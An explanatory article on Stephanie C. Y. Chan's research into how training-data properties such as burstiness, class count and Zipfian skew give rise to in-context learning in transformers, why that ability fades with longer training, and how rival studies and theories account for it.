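# Stephanie C. Y. Chan on how training data gives rise to in-context learning

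## In-context learning and the experiment Chan built to study it

Stephanie C. Y. Chan is a Staff Research Scientist at Google DeepMind who studies in-context learning, a language model's ability to learn a new task from examples in its input. She did her doctorate in computational neuroscience at Princeton, on reinforcement learning and episodic memory. She studies modern AI systems much as neuroscientists and cognitive scientists study the brain. Several of her experiments on how language models learn use no language.

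A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next token (a word or part of a word) in a text. Training makes a very large number of small corrections to the network's weights, the numbers that determine its output for a given input. After training, the weights normally stay fixed. If someone types only a question about Marie Curie's nationality, the model's answer can only come from those weights. Relying on what training has stored in the weights is called in-weights learning (IWL).

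In in-context learning (ICL), a model learns from its current input without any change to its weights. Brown, Mann and colleagues (2020), in *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners*, tested this with invented words on GPT-3, which had 175 billion weights, ten times more than any earlier model of its kind. They first gave it a few invented words, each with a definition and a sample sentence. Then they told it that a "Gigamuru" is a type of Japanese musical instrument and asked for a sentence using the word. GPT-3 wrote about a Gigamuru that the speaker's uncle had given as a gift and that the speaker loved to play at home. Because the researchers had made the word up, its meaning had to come from the prompt.

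Most prompts draw on both kinds of learning at once. *An Explanation of In-context Learning as Implicit Bayesian Inference* (Xie, Liang and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a prompt with the lines "Albert Einstein was German" and "Mahatma Gandhi was Indian", followed by "Marie Curie was". GPT-3's most likely next word is "Polish". The two examples show that the next word should be a nationality and not, say, a profession, but the fact about Curie is in the weights. Nobody can tell from the answer alone how much each kind of learning contributed, which is a good reason to study them in a network whose training data the experimenter controls completely.

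### Why GPT-3's ability was a puzzle

Networks that could learn from a handful of examples existed well before 2020, but researchers had trained them specifically to do that. In *One-shot Learning with Memory-Augmented Neural Networks*, Santoro, Bartunov and colleagues (2016) trained a network in short episodes. In each episode, the network saw images of five handwritten characters, had to name the label of each image, and received the correct label one step later. The researchers reshuffled the labels between episodes. A character labeled 3 in one episode might be labeled 1 in the next, so storing the pairing in the weights was useless. To reduce its error, the network had to hold the pairing in memory until the episode ended.

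After 100,000 episodes, the researchers stopped training and tested the network on characters it had never seen. It got 82.8% right on the second showing of a character and 98.1% on the tenth. Human participants got 57.3% and 92.4%. Vinyals, Blundell and colleagues (2016), in *Matching Networks for One Shot Learning*, stated the principle behind such training: "test and train conditions must match". They also changed the task from one batch to the next. Their network labelled a new image by taking a weighted average of the labels of the examples it was given, with more weight on the examples most similar to the new image. Researchers call this kind of training meta-training, or learning to learn.

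GPT-3 learned without meta-training, by predicting the next token of ordinary text, in which "dog" means roughly the same thing from one document to the next. It could still do three-digit arithmetic, unscramble words and translate when given worked examples in its prompt, typically 10 to 100, with no change to its weights. Brown and colleagues said they did not know whether GPT-3 was learning such tasks from scratch or recognising tasks it had met in training. They suspected that this depended on the task. The model seemed to learn invented words on the spot, whereas its ability to translate clearly had to come from training.

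Of the three explanations for in-context learning (ICL) proposed by 2022, one attributed it to the transformer, the network design that had replaced older recurrent networks at about the time ICL appeared. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) described a circuit inside transformers that forms at the same point in training as a sharp improvement in ICL. Another explanation attributed ICL to the training data. Xie and colleagues proved, for a simplified kind of text, that ICL can arise when each document has a hidden theme that the model must infer to predict what comes next.

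The third was more deflationary, and held that models may only be drawing on what they saw in training. Min, Lyu and colleagues reported in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (2022) that random labels in the examples barely hurt accuracy. Razeghi, Logan and colleagues reported in *Impact of Pretraining Term Frequencies on Few-Shot Reasoning* (2022) that models did better at arithmetic on numbers that were common in their training text. Chan has argued against this view since 2022, and against a broader, related view in *LLMs are not just statistical pattern matchers* (2025). The camps overlap. She and her co-authors counted the paper by Xie and colleagues among the deflationary ones, presumably because in its account the examples in a prompt only select a concept the model already has.

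### Attention and the induction circuit

Olsson and colleagues described a circuit that is simple enough to follow by hand and shows one way a model can learn without any change to its weights.

A transformer processes a sequence through a stack of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information from earlier positions in the sequence to the current one. A head scores how well each earlier position's content matches the current position's, turns the scores into proportions that add up to one, and brings over a blend of information in those proportions. The weights learned in training determine what counts as a match. When one earlier position gets nearly all of the attention, the head in effect copies from it.

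Take the sequence A 0 B 1 A, which Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024), in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, a paper Chan co-authored, use as an illustration. The letters stand for images and the digits for their labels. The next item should be 0, because 0 followed A the last time. One head working alone has trouble finding this out, since the position that holds the 0 contains no trace of the A before it. Two heads in different layers can manage it:

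1. In the earlier layer, a "previous-token head" copies into each position the content of the position just before it. The second position now holds "0, preceded by A" and the fourth holds "1, preceded by B".
2. In the later layer, an "induction head" compares the final A with these additions. The second position matches, because it carries "preceded by A". The head puts its attention there and copies the label, 0, to the output.

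The two heads form an induction circuit. Singh and colleagues measure an induction head's strength as its attention from the final A to the correct label minus its attention to the wrong label.

The rule is the same for any A and 0, so the circuit works on items that never occurred in training, as long as the network can represent them well enough to compare them. Olsson and colleagues proposed that large models contain a fuzzy version of the circuit, in which the earlier item only has to resemble the current one. This matters for handwriting because two people never draw a character in quite the same way.

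### The Omniglot task

In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) studied which features of training data produce ICL in a network without meta-training. They needed to vary one property of the data at a time, so they built their data from Omniglot, a collection of 1,623 handwritten characters from 50 alphabets, each drawn by 20 people. Santoro's and Vinyals's teams had used the same collection for their few-shot learners. Here, a class is one character, an exemplar is one drawing of it, and a label is the number the model must output for it.

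Every training sequence has seventeen items. The first sixteen are the context, which consists of eight images, each followed by its label. The last item is the query, an image without a label. The model must predict the query's label, and training adjusts the weights based only on that prediction.

Each character keeps the same label throughout training. This is the key difference from the 2016 work, in which Santoro and colleagues reshuffled the labels so that the weights could not store them. With enough repetition, a model in Chan's experiment could memorise some 1,600 characters and their labels, as an ordinary image classifier does, without ever using the context.

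The team varied how often the context would help. Part of the training data consisted of "bursty" sequences. Burstiness is the tendency of an item to turn up several times close together instead of evenly over time. For example, a surname that is rare in a newspaper as a whole may occur a dozen times in one article. In a bursty sequence, three of the eight context pairs show the query's class, three show another class, called the distractor, and two show other characters. Without the distractor, a model could get the answer by outputting the most frequent label instead of comparing images.

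In the remaining sequences, the researchers drew all the images at random. With 1,600 classes, the query's class appears in the context of only about one in 200 of these sequences, so the context almost never helps and the model has to rely on its weights. The researchers could adjust the share of bursty sequences, and they set it at 90% in many of the experiments.

The model was a transformer with 12 layers and about 830,000 weights, roughly 1/200,000 as many as GPT-3, plus a separate network that converted images into a form the transformer could process. It was trained without any text, so the results apply to language models only by analogy. Chan and colleagues listed symbolic inputs and next-token prediction among the things still to try. Because the model was so small, they could train several new models for each setting they tested, which would be infeasible with a model the size of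 GPT-3.

### Two tests for two strategies

In a bursty training sequence, both kinds of learning lead to the right answer. Suppose the character P has had the label 417 throughout training and is now the query. A model can recall from its weights that P is 417, or it can find an earlier P in the context and copy the 417 beside it. Both strategies give equally low training loss, so the loss doesn't show which one the model has adopted. Since neither is the correct one, Chan and colleagues speak of a model's "bias" towards one or the other.

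To find out which strategy a model uses, the team gave trained models new sequences of the same length on which the strategies lead to different results. The letters and numbers below are invented, but the sequences follow the team's design.

| Sequence | Output of a model that uses ICL | Output of a model that uses IWL | Correct label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bursty training sequence: P 417, Q 902, R 35, P 417, Q 902, S 1210, P 417, Q 902, then P | 417 | 417 | 417 |
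| ICL test: Y 1, X 0, X 0, Y 1, X 0, Y 1, Y 1, X 0, then X | 0 | no better than a guess | 0 |
| IWL test: Q 902, T 77, R 35, U 1503, S 1210, V 640, W 288, Z 951, then P | a label copied from the context, which is wrong | 417 | 417 |

In the ICL test, X and Y are characters the model has never seen. Each appears four times, and a random draw decides which is labeled 0 and which 1 in each new sequence. The model can get these labels only from the context, because its weights hold nothing about X, and even if X resembled a training character, the resemblance could not predict the draw. The team scored the test by comparing only the model's outputs for 0 and 1, so chance is 1/2. A model that has merely learned to pick a label from the context, without matching images, does no better than chance.

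The characters in this test are new, but the labels 0 and 1 each belonged to some other character during training. Chan and colleagues point out that this should make the test harder, if anything, because the model has to override an association it already has. But passing the test only shows that the model can attach a familiar label to an unfamiliar character. GPT-3 did more than that when it used "Gigamuru", a word new to it, in a sentence of its own.

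The team also ran a version of the ICL test with characters from training, for which the two strategies give different answers. If the context shows P four times with the label 0 and the model is then asked to label P, it would answer 0 from the context but 417 from its weights. Models scored only slightly higher on these familiar characters than on new ones.

In the IWL test, the context doesn't contain the answer. Its eight characters differ from one another and from the query, and all have their usual labels from training. A model that has memorised P answers 417. An induction circuit has no earlier P to match, and since each character has a different label, any label it copies from the context will be wrong. The right answer could be any label from training, so chance accuracy is about 1/1,600 in most of the experiments.

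Because the chance levels differ so much, the same score means different things on the two tests. A score of 60% is a little better than guessing on the ICL test but nearly a thousand times better than guessing on the IWL test, where it means that the model has memorised most of the characters it was trained on. The team ran both tests repeatedly over the 500,000 steps of training, so they could follow each ability as it rose or, as sometimes happened with ICL, faded again.

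## Does the data or the architecture produce in-context learning?

In their title, Chan and colleagues credit the training data with producing in-context learning, and in most of their experiments they changed the data and kept the transformer the same. Each time, the model had to label a handwritten character, which it could do using either the context or information stored in its weights.

### Four changes to the data

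The team first varied the share of bursty sequences in training. As that share rose, the models did better on the ICL test and worse on the IWL test. They could have memorised every character and ignored the context, but with enough bursty sequences they used the context.

Next the researchers held the bursty share at 90% and raised the number of characters from 100 to 1,600. ICL improved again and IWL got worse. IWL fell partly because each character appeared a sixteenth as often, which left less chance to memorise it. But even after the same number of encounters per character, the model with 1,600 classes was much worse at memorising. To go beyond Omniglot's 1,623 characters, the team rotated and mirrored the images, which gave 12,800 classes and increased ICL further. This increase may be partly because some characters look the same upside down, so a few images had more than one label.

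Chan and colleagues also gave each character several possible labels and picked one at random for each sequence. The label stayed the same within a sequence, much as a word with several meanings usually keeps one of them throughout a document. More labels per character led to more ICL. If a character has two equally likely labels, a model that relies on perfect memory is right half the time, while a model that uses the context is right whenever the character appears in it. The team reports only the ICL result for this change, and the IWL test would have no single right answer.

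Finally, they varied how much the images of each character differed. In the easiest version, a character had the same image every time. In the next versions they added random noise to its pixels, and in the hardest they used all 20 people's drawings. More variation tended to raise ICL and lower IWL, which surprised the researchers. Variation evidently hurt memorising more, though it makes both strategies harder, since a model that uses the context also has to recognise two different drawings as the same character.

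Burstiness and a large number of classes were both necessary. With either one missing, ICL did not emerge.

### Why hard-to-memorise classes favour ICL

Training changes a network's weights only to the extent that its predictions are wrong. A model that has already memorised the labels makes few errors, so training does little to build a circuit that copies them from the context. If the labels are hard to memorise, the errors persist, and such a circuit can reduce them.

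Musat, Pimentel and colleagues (2026), in *Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks*, proved a version of this for a two-layer transformer with one attention head per layer. Their model predicts the second item of a pair, such as the surname after "Alan". It can memorise that "Turing" usually follows, or look for an earlier "Alan" in the same text. Let f_r be the share of items so rare that the model never meets one twice, and f_v the share of cases in which a common item has an unusual partner (Alan Baker, say). Once the model has memorised the usual pairs, the training signal that reaches the induction circuit shrinks to this fraction of its former size:

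f_r + (1 − f_r) × f_v

This is the share of the data on which memory fails. If 10% of items are rare and common items have an unusual partner 20% of the time, the share is 0.10 + 0.90 × 0.20, or 28%. A higher proportion of rare items or unusual partners brings it closer to 100%. Chan's large number of classes and multiple labels also increase it.

Musat and colleagues also proved that burstiness strengthens the signal. If the relevant pair appears b times in the context, the induction circuit gets about b times the signal, provided the context is long compared with b. Chan's contexts, with three relevant pairs out of eight, are too short for this to hold exactly. The theorem explains why burstiness favoured ICL in Chan's experiments better than it explains the timing. In the simplified transformer, memorising comes first and holds ICL back, whereas some of Chan's models began with ICL and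 moved to memorising later.

Burstiness may also help by letting induction heads form sooner. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that induction heads take longer to form when contexts are longer, and suggests that burstiness effectively shortens the context by bringing items of the same class closer together.

### Zipfian data and the coexistence of both kinds of learning

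In all these experiments, more ICL meant less IWL. Large language models have both, and Chan and colleagues suspected that this was because natural data is skewed. Every character had been equally common in the earlier experiments, so they now drew the 12,800 classes from a Zipfian distribution, in which the class of rank x has a probability proportional to 1/x^α, and varied the exponent α from 0 (no skew) to 3.

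When α = 1, the class of rank x accounts for roughly 1/(10x) of all draws, because the fractions 1/1, 1/2, 1/3 and so on down to 1/12,800 add up to about 10. The most common class makes up about 10% of draws, and the top ten together make up about 29%. The class ranked 10,000th makes up about 0.001%, or one draw in 100,000. Without skew, every class would make up about 0.008%. The skew makes a few classes common enough to memorise easily, but it makes about nine in ten rarer than they would be without it.

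The team averaged accuracy over steps 400,000 to 500,000 of training. When all classes were equally common, the models learned in context but not in weights. As the Zipf exponent rose, making the class frequencies more skewed, the models got better at recalling the ten most common classes and worse at in-context learning. Accuracy was high on both when the exponent was near 1. At 3, memorising also got worse, because three classes made up 97% of the data and the model rarely saw the rest.

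The exponent that best describes natural languages is also about 1. Chan and colleagues call this a coincidence and note that the best value may differ under other training conditions. It may also depend on when training stops.

Accuracy on the 12,790 classes outside the top ten was at chance for every exponent, so the models did not memorise rare classes on any large scale. They could still have memorised a few dozen classes just below the top ten, since that would barely change an average over so many classes.

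The coexistence was also less complete than the main scores suggest. When the team let the models choose from all the labels in the ICL test, instead of only the two in the context, those trained at exponent 1 did worse because they often gave a label that wasn't in the context. They could pick the right label when limited to those two, but they didn't reliably use the context without that restriction.

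Skewed data can also have drawbacks. In *How Does the Pretraining Distribution Shape In-Context Learning?*, Azizian and Hasan (2025) studied models that learn mathematical processes from examples. They found that training data with many extreme cases helped a model pick the right task when conditions changed, but hurt its generalisation, especially when data were scarce.

### The case for the architecture

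The same data did not produce in-context learning in every network. Chan and colleagues replaced the transformer with a simple recurrent network (RNN) and a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which is also recurrent. Recurrent networks read a sequence one item at a time and have to store whatever they will need later in an internal state of fixed size, whereas a transformer can look back at every earlier item directly.

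The team used 1,600 classes and 90% bursty sequences, and tried 15 training settings for each type of network at each of two depths. No recurrent network beat chance on the ICL test. The transformers also matched or slightly beat the recurrent networks on the IWL test, so the recurrent networks were not simply better at memorising. The networks were only roughly matched in size, with about 628,000 weights in the 12-layer LSTM and 831,000 in the transformer. Chan and colleagues concluded that "architecture and data are both key", because transformers trained on the wrong data also failed.

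Lee, Jiang and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2023), in *Is Attention Required for ICL?*, seemed to contradict the first half of that. They tested thirteen architectures, including three recurrent networks, two convolutional ones and two transformers, and found ICL in all of them. But they used tasks such as associative recall, in which the network is given "a 1, b 3, c 2, b" and must output 3, and they drew new pairings for every sequence. This is meta-training, and it shows that an architecture can learn in context when no other strategy works, whereas Chan asked which networks do so when they could memorise instead.

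Even on these tasks, the architectures performed very differently. On the hardest version of associative recall, with 40 symbols, the simple RNN averaged 11% over all its training runs and the LSTM averaged 16%, while a transformer with the Llama 2 design averaged 80%.

Lee and colleagues also ran Chan's Omniglot task in 1,512 training runs, varying only the share of bursty sequences. Without bursty sequences, no architecture showed ICL. When half the sequences were bursty, the Llama 2 transformer and Hyena, which has no attention, tended strongly towards ICL. GPT-2, also a transformer, needed a larger share of bursty sequences. Even when all the sequences were bursty, the recurrent and convolutional networks mostly memorised.

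In their best runs, however, all three recurrent networks did learn in context, and only LightConv, a convolutional network, never did. Lee and colleagues attributed the recurrent networks' successes to luck in the search over training settings. So Chan's finding that recurrent networks cannot do this task was too strong, but the results still support the weaker claim that they seldom do. Hyena did well without attention, so attention isn't essential either. Xie and colleagues had already shown that ICL isn't unique to transformers by finding it in LSTMs trained on their simplified text.

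One likely reason for the difference is that recurrent networks need more width than transformers to look up an earlier item by its content. Arda, Cayci and Eryilmaz (2026), in *A Comparative Analysis of Attention Versus State-Space Models for In-Context Learning*, compared transformers with state-space models, a newer family that, like recurrent networks, compresses the past into a state. To find one of R earlier items by its content, attention needed a width that grew with the logarithm of R, while the state-space models they analysed needed a width that grew roughly in proportion to R. In experiments with 8 to 128 items, a transformer did well with a total width between 10 and 24, while Mamba-2, a state-space model, needed a width that grew rapidly with the number of items.

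When the item was always a fixed number of steps back, Mamba-2 had the advantage instead. The smallest transformer memory that worked was 5.2 times as large as Mamba-2's.

This fits the recurrent networks' failures, since Chan's task is a lookup by content, but capacity can't be the full explanation because a bursty sequence contains only four different characters to remember. Arda and colleagues also measured each design's best performance on tasks that required the context, so their results don't show which strategy a network will learn when it could also memorise.

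In *You Don't Need Feature Learning to Do In-Context Learning*, Turnbull and Simon (2026) used no neural networks at all. They used kernel machines, which predict by comparing a new input with stored training inputs using a fixed measure of similarity. Each prompt contained several pairs of inputs and outputs that followed a linear rule, and the machine had to apply the rule to one more input. After training on only 16 rules, the machine could apply rules that were not in its training data. ICL on simple problems therefore requires neither attention nor an induction circuit. This problem is much simpler than labeling handwriting, however, and Turnbull and Simon say that networks that learn their own features do ICL more efficiently.

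### Do models learn from the context or only retrieve?

Chan and colleagues presented their results as evidence against the view that language models only draw on what they were trained on. Their models passed the ICL test on characters that were not in their training data. This shows that ordinary training on the right data, without meta-training, can produce a network that learns a new pairing from its context.

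The test was only partly new to the model because it reused the labels 0 and 1 from training. In the Zipfian experiments, these were the two most common labels. Chan and colleagues suggest that future models could build new labels from familiar pieces, as language models build unfamiliar words from known tokens.

More importantly, the procedure was not new either, because nine in ten training sequences had rewarded the model for finding a matching character and copying its label. Someone who accepts Xie's account could say that the model had stored "copy the label of the match" as a concept and retrieved it during the test. *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2026) classes ICL as retrieval if the model met the task in training, even if the particular sequence is new. By that definition, whether the model was retrieving depends on whether "the task" means the familiar copying rule or the new assignment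 of labels to characters. The experiment refutes the claim that models can only recall stored facts, but it doesn't show that they can acquire a new kind of skill from a prompt.

It also doesn't conflict with the finding by Min and colleagues that random labels in the examples barely hurt accuracy. A language model can classify a familiar kind of sentence without correct labels in the examples, because it has already learned what the words mean. Chan's models had no such prior learning to use, so they needed the correct labels.

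A small experiment by Lee and colleagues illustrates the difference. They trained language models with about 33 million weights on simple children's stories, then gave them examples such as "Lilly played with her friends. Lilly is happy." More examples improved accuracy at first. The researchers then swapped "happy" and "sad" throughout, so that the models had to follow the examples rather than what they had learned in training. Most architectures failed. Lee and colleagues thought the models had mainly learned from the examples that the answer was one of those two words. Hyena did better, but they could not explain why.

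Turnbull and Simon give a theoretical reason why the two sides may be describing the same learner at different stages. If training covers a limited set of tasks, the best strategy for the training objective is retrieval, which assumes that every prompt comes from that set. On this view, a model handles new tasks only because it hasn't fully reached that strategy. In their theory, the kernel machine first learns a simple approximation that also works for new tasks, then memorises the training tasks if it has enough data. They also delayed memorisation in transformers by changing the statistical pattern of the existing tasks, without adding more. If that holds more widely, the number of classes in Chan's experiments may partly be a proxy for a subtler property of how the classes are distributed.

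### Tests closer to real language

The word "dog" is the same token every time, whereas two drawings of a handwritten character never match exactly. Bratulić, Mittal and colleagues (2025), in *Unlocking In-Context Learning for Natural Datasets Beyond Language Modelling*, argue that exact repetition is an important reason ICL emerges so readily from text. In their experiments, bursty sequences produced ICL on Omniglot but not on three harder image datasets, which included photographs of objects and textures. When they put exact copies of the query image into the context, ICL emerged on all three. On Omniglot, a single copy was enough.

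This is compatible with Chan's apparently opposite finding, that variation within a class promotes ICL, if what matters is how hard matching is compared with memorising. In Chan's easiest version, the image of a character never changed during training, so memorising was easy too. Bratulić's copies made matching trivial within a sequence, but the images of a class still varied between sequences. With photographs, matching without copies was probably too hard for the induction circuit to start forming.

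Aoyama, Wilcox and Schneider (2025) studied this question in text in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*. They trained small GPT-2 models on a billion tokens from the web and varied how many stretches of text contained a repeated pair of neighbouring tokens. More repetition gave stronger induction heads. When only 30% of the stretches contained a repeated pair, no induction heads formed.

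They then generated artificial text from the word-pair statistics of web text and controlled two quantities separately. Frequency is how often a token A recurs after an earlier "A B", and reliability is how often B then follows. Reliability mattered more than twice as much. Induction heads formed when frequency was 10% and reliability was 90%, but not when the two numbers were swapped, although the text contained just as many repeated pairs. Chan's bursty sequences were perfectly reliable, because a character kept its label throughout a sequence, so her experiments could not have shown that reliability matters more than frequency.

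Aoyama and colleagues found a smaller role for the Zipfian distribution. In fully synthetic text, the token distribution made no difference when repetition was very high or very low. It mattered near the threshold, where only Zipfian text whose tokens also fell into categories produced induction heads. This doesn't contradict Chan, who found that skew let ICL and IWL coexist but did not find that ICL required it. Aoyama and colleagues also measured attention heads and the copying of repeated tokens, and did not test whether the models could learn a task from examples. Other researchers have attributed that ability in language models to a different set of heads.

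In *Contrast Matters*, Malu, Malu and colleagues (2026) further trained four open language models, with one to eight billion weights, on practical language tasks: translation, writing database queries and turning sentences into formal commands. Each prompt included a few solved examples. Because a sentence to be translated may resemble an example but rarely repeats it exactly, they replaced burstiness with graded similarity between the examples and the target.

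When trained with randomly chosen examples, which correspond to Chan's non-bursty sequences, the models gradually lost their ability to use the context. Even a near-duplicate of the target in the prompt hardly helped them. When trained with the most similar examples available, they kept that ability but learned less in their weights. They became somewhat more prone to copying from examples that didn't fit, and on most of the tasks they did worse when the prompt contained nothing similar.

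The best results came from mixing prompts with random examples, prompts with similar examples, and prompts with one similar example among random ones. Models trained on this mixture did well across the whole range of similarity. Malu and colleagues stress the contrast within a single prompt, which they say burstiness alone does not ensure. The distractor in Chan's bursty sequences provided a simple form of this contrast. The four models could already learn in context before this extra training, so the experiment shows which data preserve the ability in real language tasks, but not which data first create it.

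## Does in-context learning last as training continues?

Chan and colleagues stopped their 2022 runs after 500,000 training steps. In *The Transient Nature of Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers* (2023), joint first authors Singh and Chan and their colleagues ran most of theirs for 50 million. They used the same 12-layer transformer, with 1,600 characters and 20 drawings of each, and made every training sequence bursty, so the context always contained the answer. In-context learning (ICL) rose, peaked after the 500,000-step mark, and then slowly faded, a pattern the team call transience. Accuracy on the in-weights learning (IWL) test rose slowly, and the training loss kept falling.

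Some of the 2022 runs had already shown ICL fading, but only when part of the training data was not bursty. This is because copying from the context cannot solve a sequence that lacks the answer. In the 2023 runs, copying could solve every sequence, and ICL still faded. The network had not run out of new sequences either, since it was trained on at most 1.6 billion of about 10²⁷ possible ones. But the sequences were built from only 32,000 drawings, so each drawing was the query about 50,000 times, which gave the network many chances to memorise it.

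### What delays the fading and what may prevent it

The team then varied the network and the data:

| Change | Peak of ICL | Fading |
|---|---|---|
| More layers | No clear trend | About as fast |
| Wider embedding (more numbers per position) | Higher | Slower |
| More drawings per character, from 10 to 20 | Higher | Faster |
| More characters | Higher | Slower |
| Zipf exponent of 1 instead of 0 | Much later | Slower |
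| Zipf exponent of 2 | ICL never appears | None to observe |
| Llama token embeddings instead of images | Lower | Sooner |
| Moderate L2 regularisation | ICL still appears | None by the end of the run |

To compare the effects of more characters and more drawings per character, the team built two datasets of 256,000 drawings each. One had 12,800 characters with 20 drawings of each, and the other had 1,600 characters with 160 drawings of each. ICL peaked higher and faded more slowly with more characters, perhaps because each character appeared less often and was harder to memorise.

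The Llama experiment moved closer to language by using token embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent tokens inside a language model. The team took embeddings from four Llama models and grouped them into 3,200 classes of five tokens. ICL appeared from only some sets of starting weights, but it faded whenever it appeared. The task was still to label a query using eight labelled examples, so the experiment tested new inputs, not language modelling.

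Of all these changes, only L2 regularisation seemed to stop the fading. It adds a penalty to the loss that grows with the sum of the squared weights. With a moderate penalty, ICL lasted to the end of training and IWL faded instead, leaving little or none, which suggests that ICL needs smaller weights than IWL. When the penalty was too strong, ICL faded again and the network never learned to memorise. The only way the team found to keep both abilities was to stop training at the right time.

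### The first explanation: competition

Singh and colleagues suspected that the circuits for ICL and IWL compete for room in the residual stream, the shared channel that carries information between a transformer's layers. A wider embedding gives this channel more room, and ICL faded more slowly in wider networks. To test whether width simply made the networks better at ICL, the team trained some networks on data that only ICL could solve and others on data that only IWL could solve. Extra width helped IWL but did not consistently help ICL, so they attributed the slower fading to reduced competition.

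They also applied weight decay, which shrinks weights during training, to one part of the network at a time. ICL still faded with weight decay on only the attention layers, but it faded less with weight decay on the image encoder or the MLPs. MLPs are the parts of a transformer that process each position separately, and earlier research had located stored facts in them. This is good evidence that memorising drives the fading, but weaker evidence of a shortage of room, since anything that slowed memorising might have had the same effect.

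Competition also leaves a puzzle. If training favours memorising in the end, why does ICL appear at all?

### The final strategy still uses the context

Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues, including Chan, reproduced the fading of in-context learning in a network small enough to analyse in detail (*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning*, 2025). The network had two layers of attention and no MLPs. Each sequence contained two labelled images and a query, drawn from 12,800 characters.

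Suppose character X has the label 24 throughout training, and Y has the label 25. In one test, the context paired X's usual label with a different character, as in "Z 24, Y 25, X". By the end of training, the network favoured 24 over 25 in 98.7% of such cases. When the context did not contain the correct label, accuracy was only 0.08%, against a chance level of 0.008%. The network had stored the link between X and 24 in its weights, but it could use that link only when 24 appeared in the context. The team call this strategy context-constrained in-weights learning (CIWL).

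Another test swapped the labels, as in "X 25, Y 24, X". A network that uses ICL answers 25, the label beside X in the context, while one that uses CIWL answers 24, the label X had in training. The network mostly gave the context label at first and the training label by the end. Both strategies were present between roughly 3 million and 20 million training sequences, and the balance shifted gradually.

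CIWL may not be the final strategy of every transformer. Small networks with MLPs relied more on pure memorisation when there were few characters and few drawings of each. In another setting with MLPs, ICL faded and later returned, so the team made no claims about those networks' final strategy.

### How one strategy helps the other form

The two strategies use nearly the same second layer, which selects one of the labels in the context and copies it. For ICL, the two layers form an induction circuit, so the first-layer heads at each label attend to the image before it. For CIWL, those heads attend to the label itself, and the second layer copies the label that the weights associate with the query.

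The team checked this by swapping layers between stages of training. They put the final second layer into earlier versions of the network, and the switch from ICL to CIWL still happened at the usual time. When they froze the first layer at any stage, the network's behaviour stopped changing.

This overlap helps explain why ICL appears. The team trained a new network on data with randomly changing labels, a task that only ICL can solve. The network's loss hardly fell for a long time. When they gave it the second layer of a network that had finished the ordinary training, it learned ICL quickly. So ICL was easier to learn when another strategy was also possible.

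But that second layer might have helped because it had served ICL earlier in its own training. So the team took second layers from a network whose data allowed CIWL but not ICL. A new network could still learn ICL with layers taken between about 10 million and 32 million training sequences, but not with earlier or later ones, presumably because those were too unformed or too specialised. Once CIWL had fully formed, further training on bursty data did not produce ICL.

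The team calls this mixture of cooperation and competition "coopetition", a term from game theory. ICL appears because it reduces the loss, lies close to the path towards CIWL and forms faster than CIWL. CIWL can develop without ICL, and did so at almost the same pace when the team blocked ICL.

### A loss function that reproduces the rise and fall

Singh and colleagues reduced this explanation to a loss function with no transformer in it:

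(‖a\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − a⊗b⊗c‖² + μ) × ‖d\*⊗b\*⊗c\* − d⊗b⊗c‖² + α‖a⊗d‖²

Training adjusts four vectors (lists of numbers) called a, b, c and d. The stars mark their target values. The symbol ⊗ means multiplying every number in one vector by every number in the next, so the result is zero if any vector is zero. Similarly, a circuit does nothing until all its parts are in place.

- The product a⊗b⊗c represents ICL, and the first squared difference measures how far ICL is from complete.
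- The product d⊗b⊗c represents CIWL, and the second squared difference measures how far CIWL is from complete. Both strategies contain b and c, which stand for the shared second layer, while a and d stand for the two possible roles of the first layer.
- The multiplication sign between the two errors means that completing either strategy lowers the loss.
- The number μ is a handicap for ICL, an error that remains even when ICL is complete.
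- The last term is the cost of having a and d at the same time, because the first layer cannot fully play both roles. The number α sets the size of this cost and has nothing to do with the Zipf exponent.

The team set μ and α to 0.1. If a completely unlearned strategy counts as an error of 1, and having both a and d in full costs α, the loss comes to roughly:

| What the model has learned | Loss when μ = 0.1 | Loss when μ = 0 |
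|---|---|---|
| Neither strategy | 1.1 | 1 |
| ICL only | 0.1 | 0 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| CIWL only | 0 | 0 |

ICL forms first because its vector, a, has 20 numbers, while CIWL's vector, d, has 160, and longer vectors take longer to learn. When μ is 0.1, ICL brings the loss down to about 0.1. A small increase in d then reduces the CIWL error by more than it increases the last term, the penalty for having both, so d keeps growing. As d grows, the penalty pushes a towards zero until only CIWL is left. When μ is 0, ICL alone brings the loss to zero, so increasing d cannot lower it further. The penalty then pushes d to zero, and ICL stays.

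In the simulation, CIWL briefly got worse while ICL was forming. The team then found a similar setback in the loss curves of the real transformer.

A stronger test removed the handicap in a real network. On Omniglot, ICL has to match two different drawings of a character, whereas CIWL matches a drawing to a label that never changes. The team suspected that this difference was the source of μ, so they made the relevant context image identical to the query. Training still used 20 drawings of each character, so memorising was as hard as before.

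ICL then persisted in the two-layer network, where accuracy on the swapped-label test rose to 100% and stayed there. ICL also showed no sign of fading in the 12-layer transformer from the 2023 experiments, but this result is less conclusive because ICL had only partly faded in the ordinary run used for comparison. Still, these results are better evidence for the explanation than the matching curves, because the team chose the vector sizes and the values of μ and α for those curves. Bratulić and colleagues found that exact copies also help ICL to appear in the first place.

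### Rival explanations of the fading

Nguyen and Reddy (2024), in *Differential learning kinetics govern the transition from memorization to generalization*, explain why ICL fades without assuming that it shares circuits with memorisation. In their simplified network, attention does ICL, an MLP memorises, and the network adds their outputs. The two affect each other only through the error left to correct. The MLP memorises a small set of items before ICL can form, but with more than about 10,000 items, ICL forms first and removes most of the error, so memorising continues very slowly. Once the MLP has memorised the items, regularisation erodes the attention weights, which are no longer needed.

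In their transformer, ICL faded when they regularised attention more heavily than the MLP. This agrees with the 2023 finding that weight decay on the MLPs helped preserve ICL. It does not explain the basic 2023 result, in which ICL faded without any regularisation.

The two explanations also disagree about whether the option of memorising helps ICL to form. In Nguyen and Reddy's account, memorising can only slow ICL down, because it removes the errors from which ICL would have developed. Musat and colleagues likewise prove that a memorising circuit reduces the training signal for ICL. Singh and colleagues, however, found that the option of CIWL sped ICL up. The difference probably comes from the networks. In the two theoretical models, memorising bypasses the attention heads that ICL uses, so the two strategies share no layer through which one could help the other.

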